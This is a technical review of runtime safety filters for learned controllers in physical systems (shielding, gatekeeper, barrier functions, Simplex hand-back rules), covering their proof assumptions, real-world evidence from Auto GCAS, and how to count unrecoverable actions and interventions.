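Kim and colleagues prove that shielding is a special case of gatekeeper. A period T is valid if the plant can follow the learned controller for T, switch to the backup, stay safe and finish in the terminal set. Shielding allows a command if one time step is a valid period, while gatekeeper allows it if any period up to a search limit is valid. Since one time step is among these periods, gatekeeper allows every command that shielding allows, provided both use the same model and backup. It may also allow other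 commands, because a longer period may be valid when one time step is not. The two methods coincide if the search limit is a single step.

The theorem compares single decisions made from the same state. Once the two methods decide differently, the plant is in a different state under each, so the theorem does not guarantee that gatekeeper will keep the learned controller in control for longer over a whole run.

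gatekeeper's flexibility also has a price. It can let the plant leave the recoverable region, as long as the learned controller will bring it back before the planned switch. During that period, an immediate switch to the backup might fail, so safety depends on the learned controller doing what the simulation predicted. This works if the network outputs one definite action for each state and does not change in the meantime. Random exploration or retraining during the planned period could invalidate the prediction, unless the decision module stores the simulated commands and executes those. Shielding avoids this problem because the only learned command it relies on is the one it is about to execute.

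The third method uses backup control barrier functions and does not switch at all. The filter simulates the backup from the current state and measures the safety margin at each point along the trajectory, as well as the margin by which the trajectory ends inside the terminal set. It then solves a small optimisation problem at every step:

minimise ‖u − u_learned‖², subject to (rate of change of each margin) + α(margin) ≥ 0

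The result is the command closest to the learned controller's proposal that does not reduce any margin too quickly. The function α plays the same role as σ in a barrier certificate. A rover approaching a wall would slow down gradually instead of driving at full speed and braking hard at the last moment. The backup's command need never reach the plant, because the method uses the backup's simulated trajectory only to set the constraints.

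Kim and colleagues prove a weaker relationship between this method and gatekeeper. If the barrier functions leave the proposed command unchanged in a state and in all nearby states from which the backup would succeed, gatekeeper also allows the command. States at the edge of the region where the barrier functions leave the command unchanged can be exceptions, because the barrier functions may intervene immediately afterwards, and gatekeeper then finds no period longer than zero for which to apply the command.

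All three methods depend on the backup. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) derives bounds on how far gatekeeper's trajectories can fall short of the optimum and examines how the choice of backup and terminal set affects them.

The simulations also require a model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) learns one from data, with an uncertainty range for each prediction. Its filter checks whether the backup would bring the whole range of predicted states back to a known safe set. This certifies recoverability only with high probability, and the failure probabilities allowed at each step add up. If each step is allowed a failure probability of one in ten thousand, the bound on the failure probability for a 500-step run is 5 percent. The checks also take up most of the training time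 if the filter runs at every step.

### How much control the three methods leave

Kim and colleagues compared the three simulation methods on a simulated corridor and a simulated highway, using the same backup for all three in each task. In the corridor, the robot has to reach a goal at the end while the obstacle repeatedly sweeps through, and the robot can stay safely only in the side pocket or at the goal. On the highway, the backup is again to change to the empty lane, although the car's own lane is clear.

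The percentages below are the shares of steps on which the filter left the nominal controller's command unchanged. The last two columns give the average computing time per decision in milliseconds.

| Method | Hallway | Reached hallway goal | Highway | Time, hallway | Time, highway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 100% | 10.9 | 3.6 |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | no | 67.5% | 1.3 | 2.6 |
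| Backup control barrier functions | 28.8% | no | 60.8% | 10.3 | 27.9 |

With shielding, the robot repeatedly sets off from the pocket and retreats when the obstacle approaches. Past a certain point in the corridor, it could not get back to the pocket in time, although it could still reach the goal by continuing. Shielding tests only a retreat that begins a tenth of a second later, so it never lets the robot past that point. With gatekeeper, which searches up to ten seconds ahead, the robot waits in the pocket for the obstacle to pass once and leaves when the simulation finds a longer drive that ends safely.

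On the highway, all three methods get the car to its destination, though with shielding and the barrier functions it changes lanes unnecessarily.

gatekeeper's longer search need not make it slow. The candidate periods are independent of one another, so a computer can simulate them in parallel. This reduced the average time to 1.3 milliseconds in the hallway and 3.0 on the highway, about the same as for shielding. The search limit and the spacing between candidates still matter, as a short or coarse search can make gatekeeper behave almost exactly like shielding.

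These results are averages of only five trials per task with random starting conditions, and the paper reports no measure of variation. Panagou, who co-wrote the paper, also helped to develop gatekeeper. The nominal controllers were hand-designed and headed sensibly towards their destinations. gatekeeper benefits most from such controllers, because it can find a long safe period only if the controller behaves well for several seconds. With an erratic neural network, many of the longer simulations would end in a collision, and the advantage over shielding would probably be smaller. The hallway also seems especially suited to exposing the weakness of a fixed one-step test, so the result shows that the weakness is real but gives little idea of how often it matters elsewhere.

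### When to hand control back

Shielding and gatekeeper use the same test to hand control back as to switch to the backup. They repeat it while the backup is in control and return control as soon as a command passes. Bastani gives the example of a running robot that has to slow down to avoid falling. The learned controller can resume once the robot is slow enough, so the robot need not stop completely.

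This is safe, but the two controllers may alternate rapidly. Suppose the rover used this rule with a backup that could only brake, and its learned controller kept proposing to drive towards a wall. Starting at top speed from 0.44 metres away, the rover would brake for four steps, continue at 0.16 metres per second for one step, and brake again until it stopped about 0.22 metres from the wall. From there, the decision module would block any full-power acceleration.

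Phan and colleagues therefore make the hand-back condition stricter than the mere absence of a reason to switch. Their rover gets its learned controller back only if the smallest sensor reading is at least

m × v_max × dt + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.01

where m = 5 is a chosen number of steps, v_max = 0.8 metres per second is the top speed and dt = 0.1 seconds is the time step. The first term is 0.4 metres, and the others are the safety margin, the braking distance at top speed and the sensor margin. The total is 0.81 metres, compared with the 0.41 metres at which the backup takes over at top speed. A household thermostat has a similar gap, switching the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 so that it does not click on and off continually at 20.

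The gap guarantees the learned controller a minimum period of control. Even if the controller immediately drives towards the nearest obstacle at top speed, the rover needs five steps to cover the 0.4 metres, so the decision module cannot block the controller's first five commands. A larger m makes switches rarer but keeps the slower backup in control for longer. The rule can also be too strict in confined spaces, because it uses the smallest reading in any direction. The rover is 0.2 metres wide, so it needs a corridor at least 1.82 metres wide for a clearance of 0.81 metres on both sides. In a corridor 1.5 metres wide, a learned controller that is already in control can drive down the middle at top speed, but after a single switch it will not regain control until the rover has left the corridor.

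In its general form, this rule returns control if the plant is far enough from the boundary at which the backup would take over. The paper's formula mistakenly uses the supremum of the distances to all states in which the learned controller would trigger a switch, which is in effect the distance to the farthest such state. A rover 0.3 metres from one obstacle may be several metres from a dangerous state beside another, so the formula would hand back control right next to an obstacle. The accompanying text makes clear that the formula should use the infimum, the distance to the nearest such state. The error does not affect the rover experiment, where the decision module uses the clearance formula.

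Phan and colleagues' other rule simulates the learned controller for T steps from the current state and returns control if none of its commands would trigger a switch. They use T = 10 for the pendulum and the pancreas. Because the rule tests the controller's actual behaviour, a competent network can regain control near the boundary if it is about to move away from it. Retraining can also speed up the hand-back, since a network that no longer gives a bad command can pass the test from a state where it would have failed before. The simulation takes more computation than a distance check and requires a good model for T steps ahead. Phan and colleagues report that the exact values of T and of the required distance made little difference in their experiments, but give no figures.

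The paper's appendix describes the pendulum's rule as a check for safety violations during the ten steps, while the main text describes it as a check for switches. The appendix's version would be weaker, because a pole can be within its 15-degree limit and already be unrecoverable.

### Hand-back without trusting the learned controller

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) had already introduced a general hand-back method for robot software. Its main example is a drone that patrols a city. When the drone's commercial flight controller flies fast, the drone overshoots its turning points and can hit obstacles. The designers define an outer region in which the drone is safe and a smaller inner region called "safer". The backup takes over when the drone might otherwise leave the outer region, and the flight controller can resume only after the backup has brought the drone back to the inner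 region.

Phan and colleagues describe returning control to the learned controller only if the plant will remain safe for the next two time steps whatever any controller does. Two steps are needed because the decision module checks the plant only once per time step, so the learned controller may act for a whole step before the next check. At that check, the plant will still be safe for at least one more step under any command, which gives the module time to intervene.

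Phan and colleagues object that this is conservative, since it allows for commands that the learned controller would never give. But for the same reason, the condition remains valid after retraining or a software update, or if the controller has an undetected bug. Simulating the learned controller does not give this protection if the simulated program differs from the actual one. *SOTER on ROS* (2020), which adapts the framework to a widely used robot software system, presents the Neural Simplex rule as a later alternative.

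The microgrid uses a heuristic that needs neither a simulation nor a set of reachable states. Control returns to the network if

- h(x) ≥ m·η·|dh/dt|, and
- every variable is at least m steps' largest movement away from its operating limits.

The first condition means that h would stay non-negative for m steps if it kept changing at its current rate. Damare and colleagues call the rule a disjunction in the text, which would make either condition sufficient, but their formula requires both. Because the rule uses the absolute value of dh/dt, it delays the hand-back when h is rising quickly, even though the backup is bringing the voltage under control and the plant is becoming safer.

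The opposite case is more serious. If the plant is almost steady near the edge of the certified region, dh/dt is close to zero and the first condition holds even when h is very small. The learned controller's first command could then take the plant out of the region. Damare and colleagues write that the hand-back rule does not affect safety, but their decision logic returns control without applying the switching condition to that first command. They considered using the largest possible rate of change, which would rule out an immediate switch, but rejected this because the backup might stay in control too long. A simpler correction is to test every command from the learned controller, including the first after a hand-back.

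Phan and colleagues' decision logic has the same form, but they also require that no command can trigger the switching condition in a state where hand-back is allowed. The rover's 0.81-metre rule meets this requirement for every possible command. The ten-step simulation meets it only for the command the network proposes, which is enough if the network does not change between the test and the hand-back.

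### Safe systems that never finish

None of these conditions guarantees that the plant will complete its task. Kim and colleagues' robot stayed safe with all three methods but reached the end of the hallway with only one of them. Bastani describes an extreme case in which the backup can only keep a stationary robot still. Any command to move would put the robot in a state that this backup cannot handle, so the decision module blocks every such command and the robot never moves.

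Handing control back can create a loop even with a better backup. If the plant, the backup and the learned controller are all deterministic, and the backup returns control in a state the learned controller has already visited, the learned controller will repeat the same commands and cause the same switch. The rover's backup avoids this by choosing at random among the safe headings after stopping. It then drives until there is enough clearance to hand back control, applying the switching condition to itself at every step and braking again if necessary. The learned controller will then probably resume from a new state, though the random heading may well take the rover farther from its target.

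Desai and colleagues require the backup to reach an inner region. This ensures that the backup hands control back, but not that the system makes progress between hand-backs. Sometimes the mission should end early, such as when the drone's battery runs low and the safe choice is to land before completing the patrol.

*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) addresses a weakness of simple backups, which ignore the task. The decision module still uses the simple backup to determine whether a command is recoverable. When it blocks a command, a planner searches for a short sequence of alternatives that serves the task and passes only through states from which the simple backup could take over. The planner uses the learned controller's estimates of future reward to judge where each sequence would leave the plant. A robot that cannot drive straight to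 its goal can thus go around an obstacle instead of braking in front of it. The safety argument still depends on the simple backup, so the planner cannot use states that the backup cannot handle. In Kim and colleagues' hallway, that would rule out the stretch of corridor from which the robot can reach the goal but cannot get back to the pocket.

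## What the safety guarantee assumes

The tests in the previous section judge commands differently, but most rely on the same safety argument. That argument applies to a real machine only if its premises are true of the machine at every step.

### The induction

The argument is by induction. Each step keeps the plant in the certified region, whether a tested command or the backup is in control, so a plant that starts in the region never leaves it. Damare and colleagues include this starting condition in their theorem, stating that their design keeps the microgrid safe "provided the system starts in a recoverable state".

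This argument holds for any commands the learned controller proposes, even random ones. A training program can therefore change the network's weights between any two steps without anyone having to repeat the proof. This is why Phan and colleagues can retrain their network while the plant is running and still claim the original Simplex guarantee. The exceptions are gatekeeper and the hand-back rules that simulate the network, because they rely on the network doing what the simulation predicted.

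The safety guarantee covers only the network's commands. A training program that shares a computer with the decision module can still cause an accident by slowing or crashing the module.

### The start state

The inductive safety proof does not apply if someone switches on the rover outside the certified region, for example 0.15 metres from a wall. The decision module will call the backup, but the backup is proven safe only from states inside that region. The proof can also stop applying in the middle of a run if someone puts a box 0.3 metres in front of a rover moving at top speed, because no earlier test considered the resulting state.

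Designers can check the first state before they let the learned controller act. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) builds this check into its theorem, under which the plant is safe at all later steps if the filter does not need to intervene at the first. With this check, the machine sometimes will not start until a person moves it. This is acceptable for a rover in a laboratory, but not for an aircraft that is already flying and needs control immediately.

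### Model error

Damare and colleagues derived the microgrid's certificate and switching test from an analytical model, but ran their experiments on a more detailed industrial simulator. To compare the two, they ran 100 trajectories from random starting states with the backup in control. The average voltage deviation between them was 0.04, 0.07 and 0.12 percent in the three configurations, and the largest was 0.21 percent. These deviations are small compared with the safety tolerance of 3 percent.

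However, the figures for the third configuration are doubtful. The same table gives its average and maximum deviations as 1.04 and 1.40 volts, which are 0.22 and 0.29 percent of 480 volts. Its average current deviation is also larger than the listed maximum, which is impossible.

A bigger problem is that the proof has no term for this deviation. The error bound λ covers the terms missing from the Taylor expansion and assumes that the analytical model is exact. In the test with a steadily rising voltage, the switch happened at 492.1 volts on average, 2.3 volts below the limit, so there was probably room for an error of a volt. But that margin applies to one certificate in one experiment. The comparison between the two models also used only the backup, and a network that drives the inverter differently may reach states where the models disagree more.

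The simplest reply is to add a margin. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) uses a safety function h that is non-negative in safe states, and allows a command u only if

h(f̂(x, u)) − c ≥ (1 − γ)·h(x)

where f̂ is the model, c is the margin and γ is between 0 and 1. If h is 0.10 and γ is 0.5, the model must predict a value of at least 0.05 without a margin, and at least 0.08 with a margin of 0.03. The paper defines the barrier loss as the amount by which the real h falls short of the prediction. As long as this loss never exceeds c, the real h stays non-negative. Designers then need a bound on one number instead of on every error in the model, and they can estimate it from data. The paper uses e-values, a statistical method whose conclusions remain valid even if the designers look at the results after every sample and stop when they like.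 A larger margin rules out more commands, and a very large one may rule out all of them.

A fixed margin must cover the worst plant the designers expect, even when the plant is healthy. Adaptive designs instead estimate the model's error during operation. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) extends an earlier adaptive design called L1Simplex. According to *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021), L1Simplex handles linear model errors and RSimplex handles nonlinear ones. A monitor compares the plant's actual motion with the model's prediction and smooths the difference. If the smoothed difference is larger than a healthy plant could produce, the backup controller takes over, even if the plant is well inside its safe limits. The backup then subtracts the estimated error from its own command. Because the monitor accounts for the command the plant received,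 a software bug in the main controller does not distort the monitor's estimate of physical damage.

Wang and colleagues simulated an aircraft 5,000 times with a physical failure at varying moments, and the monitor detected the failure within 0.2 seconds in 99.9 percent of runs. In the other five or so, safety depended on the ordinary test at the edge of the safe region. The proof requires known limits on the size of failures and a minimum time between them, and it does not cover sensor or actuator failures. It also shrinks the certified ellipsoid on all sides by ε, the largest distance that the damaged plant can stray from the ideal one. If ε exceeds the ellipsoid's smallest half-width, no certified region is left. Faster filtering reduces ε but can make the control loop less stable.

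Other methods also relearn the model. In *SL1-Simplex* (2020), the backup for a self-driving vehicle updates its vehicle model when the vehicle leaves its safety envelope or the measured uncertainty passes a threshold.

*LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) uses a bank of up to 250,000 candidate models with different values for conditions such as wind, payload or friction. At each step, its filter ranks the models by how well they would have predicted the last few steps and keeps every model whose error is within a set tolerance of the best. It then chooses the command closest to the original proposal among those that satisfy the safety condition under all the remaining models. A tolerance of zero keeps only the best-fitting model, and a large enough tolerance keeps the whole bank, which makes the filter as cautious as a fixed worst-case design. In simulated drone flights with abrupt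 wind reversals and an unknown payload, the drone stayed safe and reached its goal from every random start, while the adaptive and robust methods tested for comparison succeeded in between 0 and 88 percent of cases.

The proof supports a weaker claim than these results do. It assumes that at every step the filter has kept at least one model that does not overestimate the real plant's safety, and that some command satisfies the safety constraint under every model kept. AL-Sunni and colleagues prove that a sufficient tolerance exists if the bank contains such a model, but the controller cannot compute it, so they chose the tolerance by experiment. The guarantee is most doubtful in the first steps after a gust, because most of the data used to rank the models still come from the earlier wind.

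An adaptive safety filter can also interfere with an adaptive controller. *Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (2026) compares several filters in a drone simulation. Two filters without protection against model error let the drone hit an obstacle. Two adaptive filters prevented the collision, but the drone oscillated because the filter and the adaptive flight controller were correcting the same commands for different purposes. The paper's own filter avoids this by changing the reference that the flight controller follows.

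If the model is a neural network, its errors are harder to bound. A common warning sign is disagreement among an ensemble of networks trained to make the same prediction. *When World Models Lie* (2026) reports that this disagreement can stay low even when the predictions are systematically wrong. The paper instead measures past prediction errors and uses adaptive conformal inference, which widens the uncertainty range when an outcome falls outside it and narrows the range otherwise, so that the miss rate settles near a chosen value. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) use the same method in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* to adjust when a filter switches to a learned safe controller. In a car simulation and a standard safety benchmark, they found fewer safety violations than with a fixed threshold, especially in conditions unlike the training data.

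They call the result a soft guarantee, and it is much weaker than the induction. A miss rate of 5 percent over 10,000 steps allows 500 misses. Most may be harmless, but they could also occur just when the plant is close to becoming unsafe.

### Disturbances beyond the bound

Reachable sets make the induction valid again as long as disturbances stay within a known bound, but they require wider margins. Suppose the rover's designers allow for downhill slopes of up to 3 degrees. On a 3-degree slope, gravity reduces the braking rate from 1.6 to about 1.09 metres per second squared, and the required clearance at top speed rises from 0.41 to 0.50 metres. The rover has to keep this distance on flat ground too, unless it can measure the slope.

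On a 5-degree slope, a rover that starts braking 0.50 metres from an obstacle stops about 0.07 metres away, which breaks its 0.2-metre limit. The proof did not cover this case. Above about 9.4 degrees, the brakes cannot slow the rover at all, so no margin would be large enough.

Because certified regions are conservative, disturbances to a plant can exceed the assumed bound many times without causing an accident. A record without accidents is therefore weak evidence that the bound is right. Comparing measured disturbances with the bound is a more direct check.

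### What the decision module can observe

Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers know the plant's full state. They note that software can typically reconstruct missing variables from past states and actions, but that doing so is error-prone. A pendulum that is 8 degrees from upright and falling at 0.5 radians per second is outside the certified ellipsoid, but the test would place it safely inside if the software estimated that it was swinging back at that speed. If the rover's sensors overstate every distance by 5 centimetres, the module will accept a reading of 0.41 metres at top speed when the real clearance is 0.36 metres, and the rover will stop 0.16 metres from the obstacle.

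The usual reply is to require that every state consistent with the measurements be recoverable. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on a verified obstacle detector for cars that uses lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The detector will certainly find an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height is at least

k·x + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With invented values of k = 0.02 and b = 0.1 metres, it would find a half-metre obstacle from 20 metres away, but a 0.3-metre obstacle only from 10. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared could then drive at up to 56 kilometres per hour if all obstacles were at least half a metre high, but only 39 if some were as low as 0.3 metres, even with no reaction time. Better protection against small obstacles thus costs speed. The guarantee also assumes working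 sensors and obstacles that are stationary or moving away.

### Deciding in time

The round trip to the microgrid's network took 4.34 milliseconds, which delayed each command by one 3.2-millisecond period. This delay could reduce performance, but it did not undermine the safety argument, because the decision module and the backup ran without it.

A delay in the backup's own command is more dangerous. In the earlier example, the rover began to brake 0.44 metres from an obstacle and stopped 0.24 metres away. If the brakes had engaged one step late, the rover would have covered another 0.08 metres at top speed and stopped 0.16 metres away. Designers can allow for this by raising the required clearance to 0.49 metres. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* mentions NetSimplex, a version of Simplex for network connections with a bounded delay. Such designs need a firm upper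 limit on the delay, not just a low average.

The age of the measurements also matters. In Bansal and colleagues' driving experiments, the lidar supplied two measurements per second. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 7 metres between measurements.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the backup controller and the decision module run in every control cycle. If an operating-system fault crashes either one, the guarantee fails even if the control law has been proved correct. Running the two on separate hardware addresses this problem directly but requires an extra computer and the links to it. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends that engineers also monitor the assumptions, including the freshness of sensor data, the uncertainty of the state estimate and the gap between the model and the measurements.

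### The backup and its proof

A backup can be unsound because its equipment fails. The rover's braking proof does not hold if the brakes are broken, and RSimplex assumes that such failures do not happen. A backup can also be unsound because the plant enters a condition that the proof does not cover. The microgrid's battery follows different equations when charging and discharging, and Damare and colleagues considered only runs in which it stayed in one mode.

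The proof also assumes that the error bound λ is the largest possible error anywhere within the operating limits. Damare and colleagues searched for this maximum with fmincon, a MATLAB routine that can stop at a local maximum. If the true maximum is higher, the switching test may pass a command that it should block. A method that provably overestimates the maximum would prevent this, but the backup would then take over earlier.

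Like Jäger and colleagues, Wang and colleagues consider using several backups so that the learned controller can operate in more states. Engineers must then verify every backup, and the decision module must choose one whose certified region contains the current state.

### Common-cause failure

The decision module provides little protection against a fault that disables both it and the network. Phan and colleagues' rover calculates its required clearance from the same distance readings that the network receives. If a sensor fails to register an obstacle, the network may drive the rover towards it, and the decision module will not intervene.

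Damare and colleagues' attack experiments did not test falsified measurements. For each of three configurations, they searched 100,000 initial states for nearby states in which the network would give a dangerous command, and found eight, six and five. The backup prevented a violation in every case. But the simulated plant actually started in those states, so the decision module received correct information. An attacker who falsified the measurements sent to both the network and the decision module could deceive both.

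Bansal and colleagues analyse such dependencies as a graph in which faults can pass between connected components. A neural network detects obstacles, and the verified lidar detector overrides the network when it misses one. The verified detector normally makes the car brake for anything in the detector's field of view. To avoid needless stops, they let the detector use the neural network's lane detection, so that the car brakes for obstacles in its own lane and only releases the throttle for those in the next lane.

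They prove that using lane data in the monitor does not weaken protection against a fault in obstacle detection alone, if lane detection is independent of obstacle detection. It does weaken protection if both fail. Suppose a lane fault causes an unsafe command with probability 0.2 and misleads the monitor with probability 0.4, while an obstacle fault causes an unsafe command with probability 0.5. If both faults occur, their formulas give a failure probability of 0.60 with no monitor, 0.20 with a separate monitor, and 0.36 with a monitor that uses the lane data. They also prove that the monitor must not use any output on which the neural obstacle detector depends, because a fault in that output could affect both the detector and the monitor.

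Their definition of independence is too weak for this purpose. It requires only that neither function feed into the other, so two functions with a common source count as independent. In their car, lane and obstacle detection use the same end-to-end network and the same camera and lidar data. An error in any processing they share could hide an obstacle and place it in the wrong lane. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists shared representations and shared data as causes of common failure in systems that combine prediction with control or evaluation. A monitor with its own sensor and processing avoids much of this, but it costs more and will sometimes intervene because of its own errors.

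### Evidence from fighter aircraft

The clearest operational record of an automatic backup comes from the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It runs in the background during flight and pulls the aircraft up if it is about to hit the ground. The pilot plays the role of the learned controller. According to Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), Lockheed Martin and NASA developed it to prevent crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into terrain. These crashes account for 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* counts 34 such crashes among Air Force F-16s between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths.

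The Air Force began installing the system on F-16s in September 2014. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since then, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 saves and 13 pilots. In a case Fighter Sweep describes, the recovery of a student pilot's aircraft began at 8,760 feet and 652 knots, and just under 30 seconds passed between loss of control and full recovery. The programme's manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine that in the first save, during a steep strafing dive, the system acted "at the very last possible second".

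These saves are good evidence that a backup can wait until very late and still work outside the laboratory, but they are not enough to calculate a failure rate. AFRL claims that the system can prevent 98 percent of such F-16 crashes, but it helped to develop the system, and testing the claim would require the number of crashes and unnecessary pull-ups in equipped aircraft, and their flying hours. Defence Blog reports that the pilot can also override the system, whereas the induction requires the backup to act whenever a command fails the test. And since the system protects against human error, its record is weak evidence of how well a backup would handle the mistakes of neural networks, which may be more frequent or of a different kind.

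## Counting unrecoverable actions and interventions

The figures missing for Auto GCAS would be easy to collect in a simulation, where researchers can record every command and every intervention. But they still have to decide what to count, which matters because two reasonable measures can rank the same two controllers in opposite orders.

### Seven measures

| Measure | Question it answers | Who drives in the test |
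|---|---|---|
| Runs ended by an unrecoverable action | How likely is a run to contain at least one? | Learned controller alone |
| Unrecoverable actions per step | How often does the controller propose one? | Either arrangement |
| Switches per run | How often does the backup have to take over? | Both controllers |
| Share of time under the backup | How much of the driving does the backup do? | Both controllers |
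| Size of the change to the command | How far does the filter depart from the proposal? | Learned controller with filter |
| Time from switch to would-be violation | How early does the backup take over? | Both, plus a simulation without the backup |
| Safety violations | Does the plant break a limit? | Either arrangement |

The same amount of backup driving can come from few switches or many. One takeover of 100 steps and twenty takeovers of 5 steps both give the backup 100 steps of driving, but the twenty short ones are the rapid alternation that hand-back rules are meant to prevent. When Phan and colleagues ran their rover 10,000 times with both controllers, 456 runs included a switch, and the backup drove for 70,974 steps, an average of 156 steps, or nearly 16 seconds, in each of those runs. They do not give the number of switches, so these runs may have had one long takeover each or many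 short ones.

The size of the change depends on the type of filter. When the rover is at top speed, 0.44 metres from an obstacle, and the network proposes to keep going, the backup brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared, although braking at about 0.97 for that step would have kept the rover recoverable. A filter that makes the smallest safe change would therefore score better on this measure with the same network. The size also depends on the units when a controller has more than one command. The simulated car of Kim and colleagues takes two, a steering rate of up to 25 degrees per second and a torque rate of up to 8,000 newton metres per second. Torque would make up almost all of a plain sum of squared differences, so each command should first be divided by its range.

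To measure how early a switch comes, researchers can copy the state at the switch into a simulation, let the learned controller carry on alone and count the steps until it breaks a limit. If it never does, the switch was unnecessary. A long lead does not by itself show excessive caution. In the same rover example, the backup took over at the last step at which it could still succeed, three steps before the network would have crossed the 0.2-metre limit. The timing of a switch should be judged against that last workable step, so the three-step lead that Damare and colleagues measured in their microgrid is hard to interpret.

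Kim and colleagues also report how long, on average, the filter had certified that the nominal controller could continue. In their hallway, the average was 6 seconds for gatekeeper and 0.06 seconds for shielding. Shielding never certifies more than one 0.1-second step, so its average is that step multiplied by the share of commands it allowed. On the highway, gatekeeper's average was again 6 seconds, which was its search limit there. Shielding's average and gatekeeper's highway average therefore depend as much on the filter's settings as on the controller's behaviour.

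### Counting by run or by step

Phan and colleagues end a test run at the first unrecoverable action, which caps the count at one per run. The rover's initial controller reached that point in 100 of 1,000 runs with a mean length of 138.67 steps, so the rate per step is

100 / (1,000 × 138.67) ≈ 0.00072, or 7.2 per 10,000 steps

Each run can count at most one unrecoverable command, because the run then ends. This cap hides differences between controllers most when nearly every run fails. One of their pendulum controllers gave an unrecoverable command in 976 of 1,000 runs, and its runs lasted 203 steps on average. Another failed in all 1,000, after about 15 steps. The two look almost equally bad when counted by run, at 97.6 and 100 percent, but the second controller's rate per step is about fourteen times higher, at 687 per 10,000 steps compared with 48.

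Rates per step can also mislead. The table compares the rover's initial controller with the same controller after 71,000 more steps of ordinary training, each tested alone in 1,000 runs. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

| | Initial controller | After more training |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with an unrecoverable action | 100 | 108 |
| Runs that timed out | 35 | 224 |
| Runs that reached the target | 865 | 668 |
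| Mean length of a run, in steps | 138.67 | 215.7 |
| Unrecoverable actions per 10,000 steps | 7.2 | 5.0 |
| Unrecoverable actions per 100 targets reached | 11.6 | 16.2 |

The extra training made the controller slightly worse per run but clearly better per step. The per-step rate improved because of another kind of failure, runs that wandered for 500 steps and timed out without reaching the target. These runs supplied 112,000 of the later controller's 215,700 steps, which lowered the rate. Per target reached, the later controller is more dangerous. The difference between 100 and 108 runs could easily be chance, since a count of 100 in 1,000 is compatible with a true rate of about 8 to 12 percent.

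A count of violations alone has a similar weakness, because a controller that ends every run immediately never breaks a limit. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a run as failed if the controller misses its goal or exceeds a budget for unsafe behaviour. In its simulated car task, a controller trained with ordinary PPO never missed the goal but exceeded the budget in 19.5 percent of runs. A version of PPO with a safety constraint exceeded the budget in 3.7 percent of runs but missed the goal in 10.1 percent. Its combined failure rate was lower, at 13.7 percent compared with 19.5 percent for ordinary PPO. The combined rate is suitable for deciding whether to accept or reject a controller, but the separate rates are still needed to show what went wrong.

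### Alone or with the backup

The learned controller can be tested alone to see what it has learned, or with the backup to see how the plant will behave in operation. If the assumptions of the safety proof are true, the combined system has no violations even when the network issues random commands. A record of zero violations is therefore evidence about the backup, the decision module and the model. The evidence about the network in a combined test comes from how often the backup took over, how long it stayed in control and whether the plant completed its task.

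Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, tested every controller with and without a safety filter. In one task, a simulated spacecraft has to approach another in two dimensions and dock at less than 0.2 metres per second, while the filter enforces a speed limit that tightens as the two get closer. They trained ten controllers with the filter on and ten more that also received a penalty whenever it intervened.

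With the filter, the controllers trained without a penalty docked in 92 percent of test runs and the penalised ones in 73 percent. Without it, the rates fell to 34 and 46 percent, so both tests are needed to see the trade-off. Someone who will always fly with the filter has reason to prefer the unpenalised controllers, and someone who worries that it might fail has reason to prefer the penalised ones.

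A test of the controller alone also needs a rule for ending the run. Phan and colleagues stop at the first unrecoverable action, in practice the first exit from the certified region. The controller might still have recovered by itself; for example, a competent network could bring a pendulum upright from 12 degrees, which is outside the certified ellipsoid. Hamilton and colleagues stop their pendulum runs only when the pole exceeds its limit. Their count does not depend on any backup, but it also does not show how often a backup would have had to act.

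Counting every unrecoverable action in a run requires a third arrangement, in which the backup takes over each time and the run continues. This removes the cap, but the backup influences which states the network encounters next. A good backup may return the network to easy states, while a poor one may leave it beside the same obstacle, where it repeats its mistake.

### How early ending distorts the return

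When a run stops early, the controller loses the rewards it would have earned later. A higher average return can therefore mean that the controller performs better, that it runs longer, or both.

The pendulum controller of Phan and colleagues could earn up to 10 points per step for at most 500 steps. Retraining raised its average return from 1,711 to 4,547, a factor of 2.7. The average run grew from 203 to 500 steps, a factor of 2.5, while the reward per step (return divided by run length) rose only from 8.4 to 9.1, so almost all of the gain came from surviving longer. The 8 percent gain per step may also be partly an effect of length, because a longer run contains more steps in which the pole is already upright and easy to hold. For the artificial pancreas, the return rose by a factor of 2.9 and the reward per step rose from 3.8 to 4.8, a larger relative gain than the pendulum's.

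Negative rewards can reverse the effect. A rover waiting five metres from its target loses 101 points per step, so after about 200 steps it has lost more than the 20,000-point penalty for an unrecoverable action. Maximising return could therefore lead to a quick failure instead of a long, safe search. To avoid this in their pendulum task, Hamilton and colleagues added 5 points to each step's reward, which made most rewards positive and removed the incentive to end a run early.

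The rover's return is a poor guide to its safety for another reason. Three million extra training steps improved its average return by 5,817 points per run, and the number of runs with an unrecoverable action fell by 22 in 1,000. If the averages are plain sums of rewards, the penalties avoided account for

22 × 20,000 / 1,000 = 440 points per run

or about 8 percent of the improvement. Most of the rest came from reaching the target sooner or staying closer to it.

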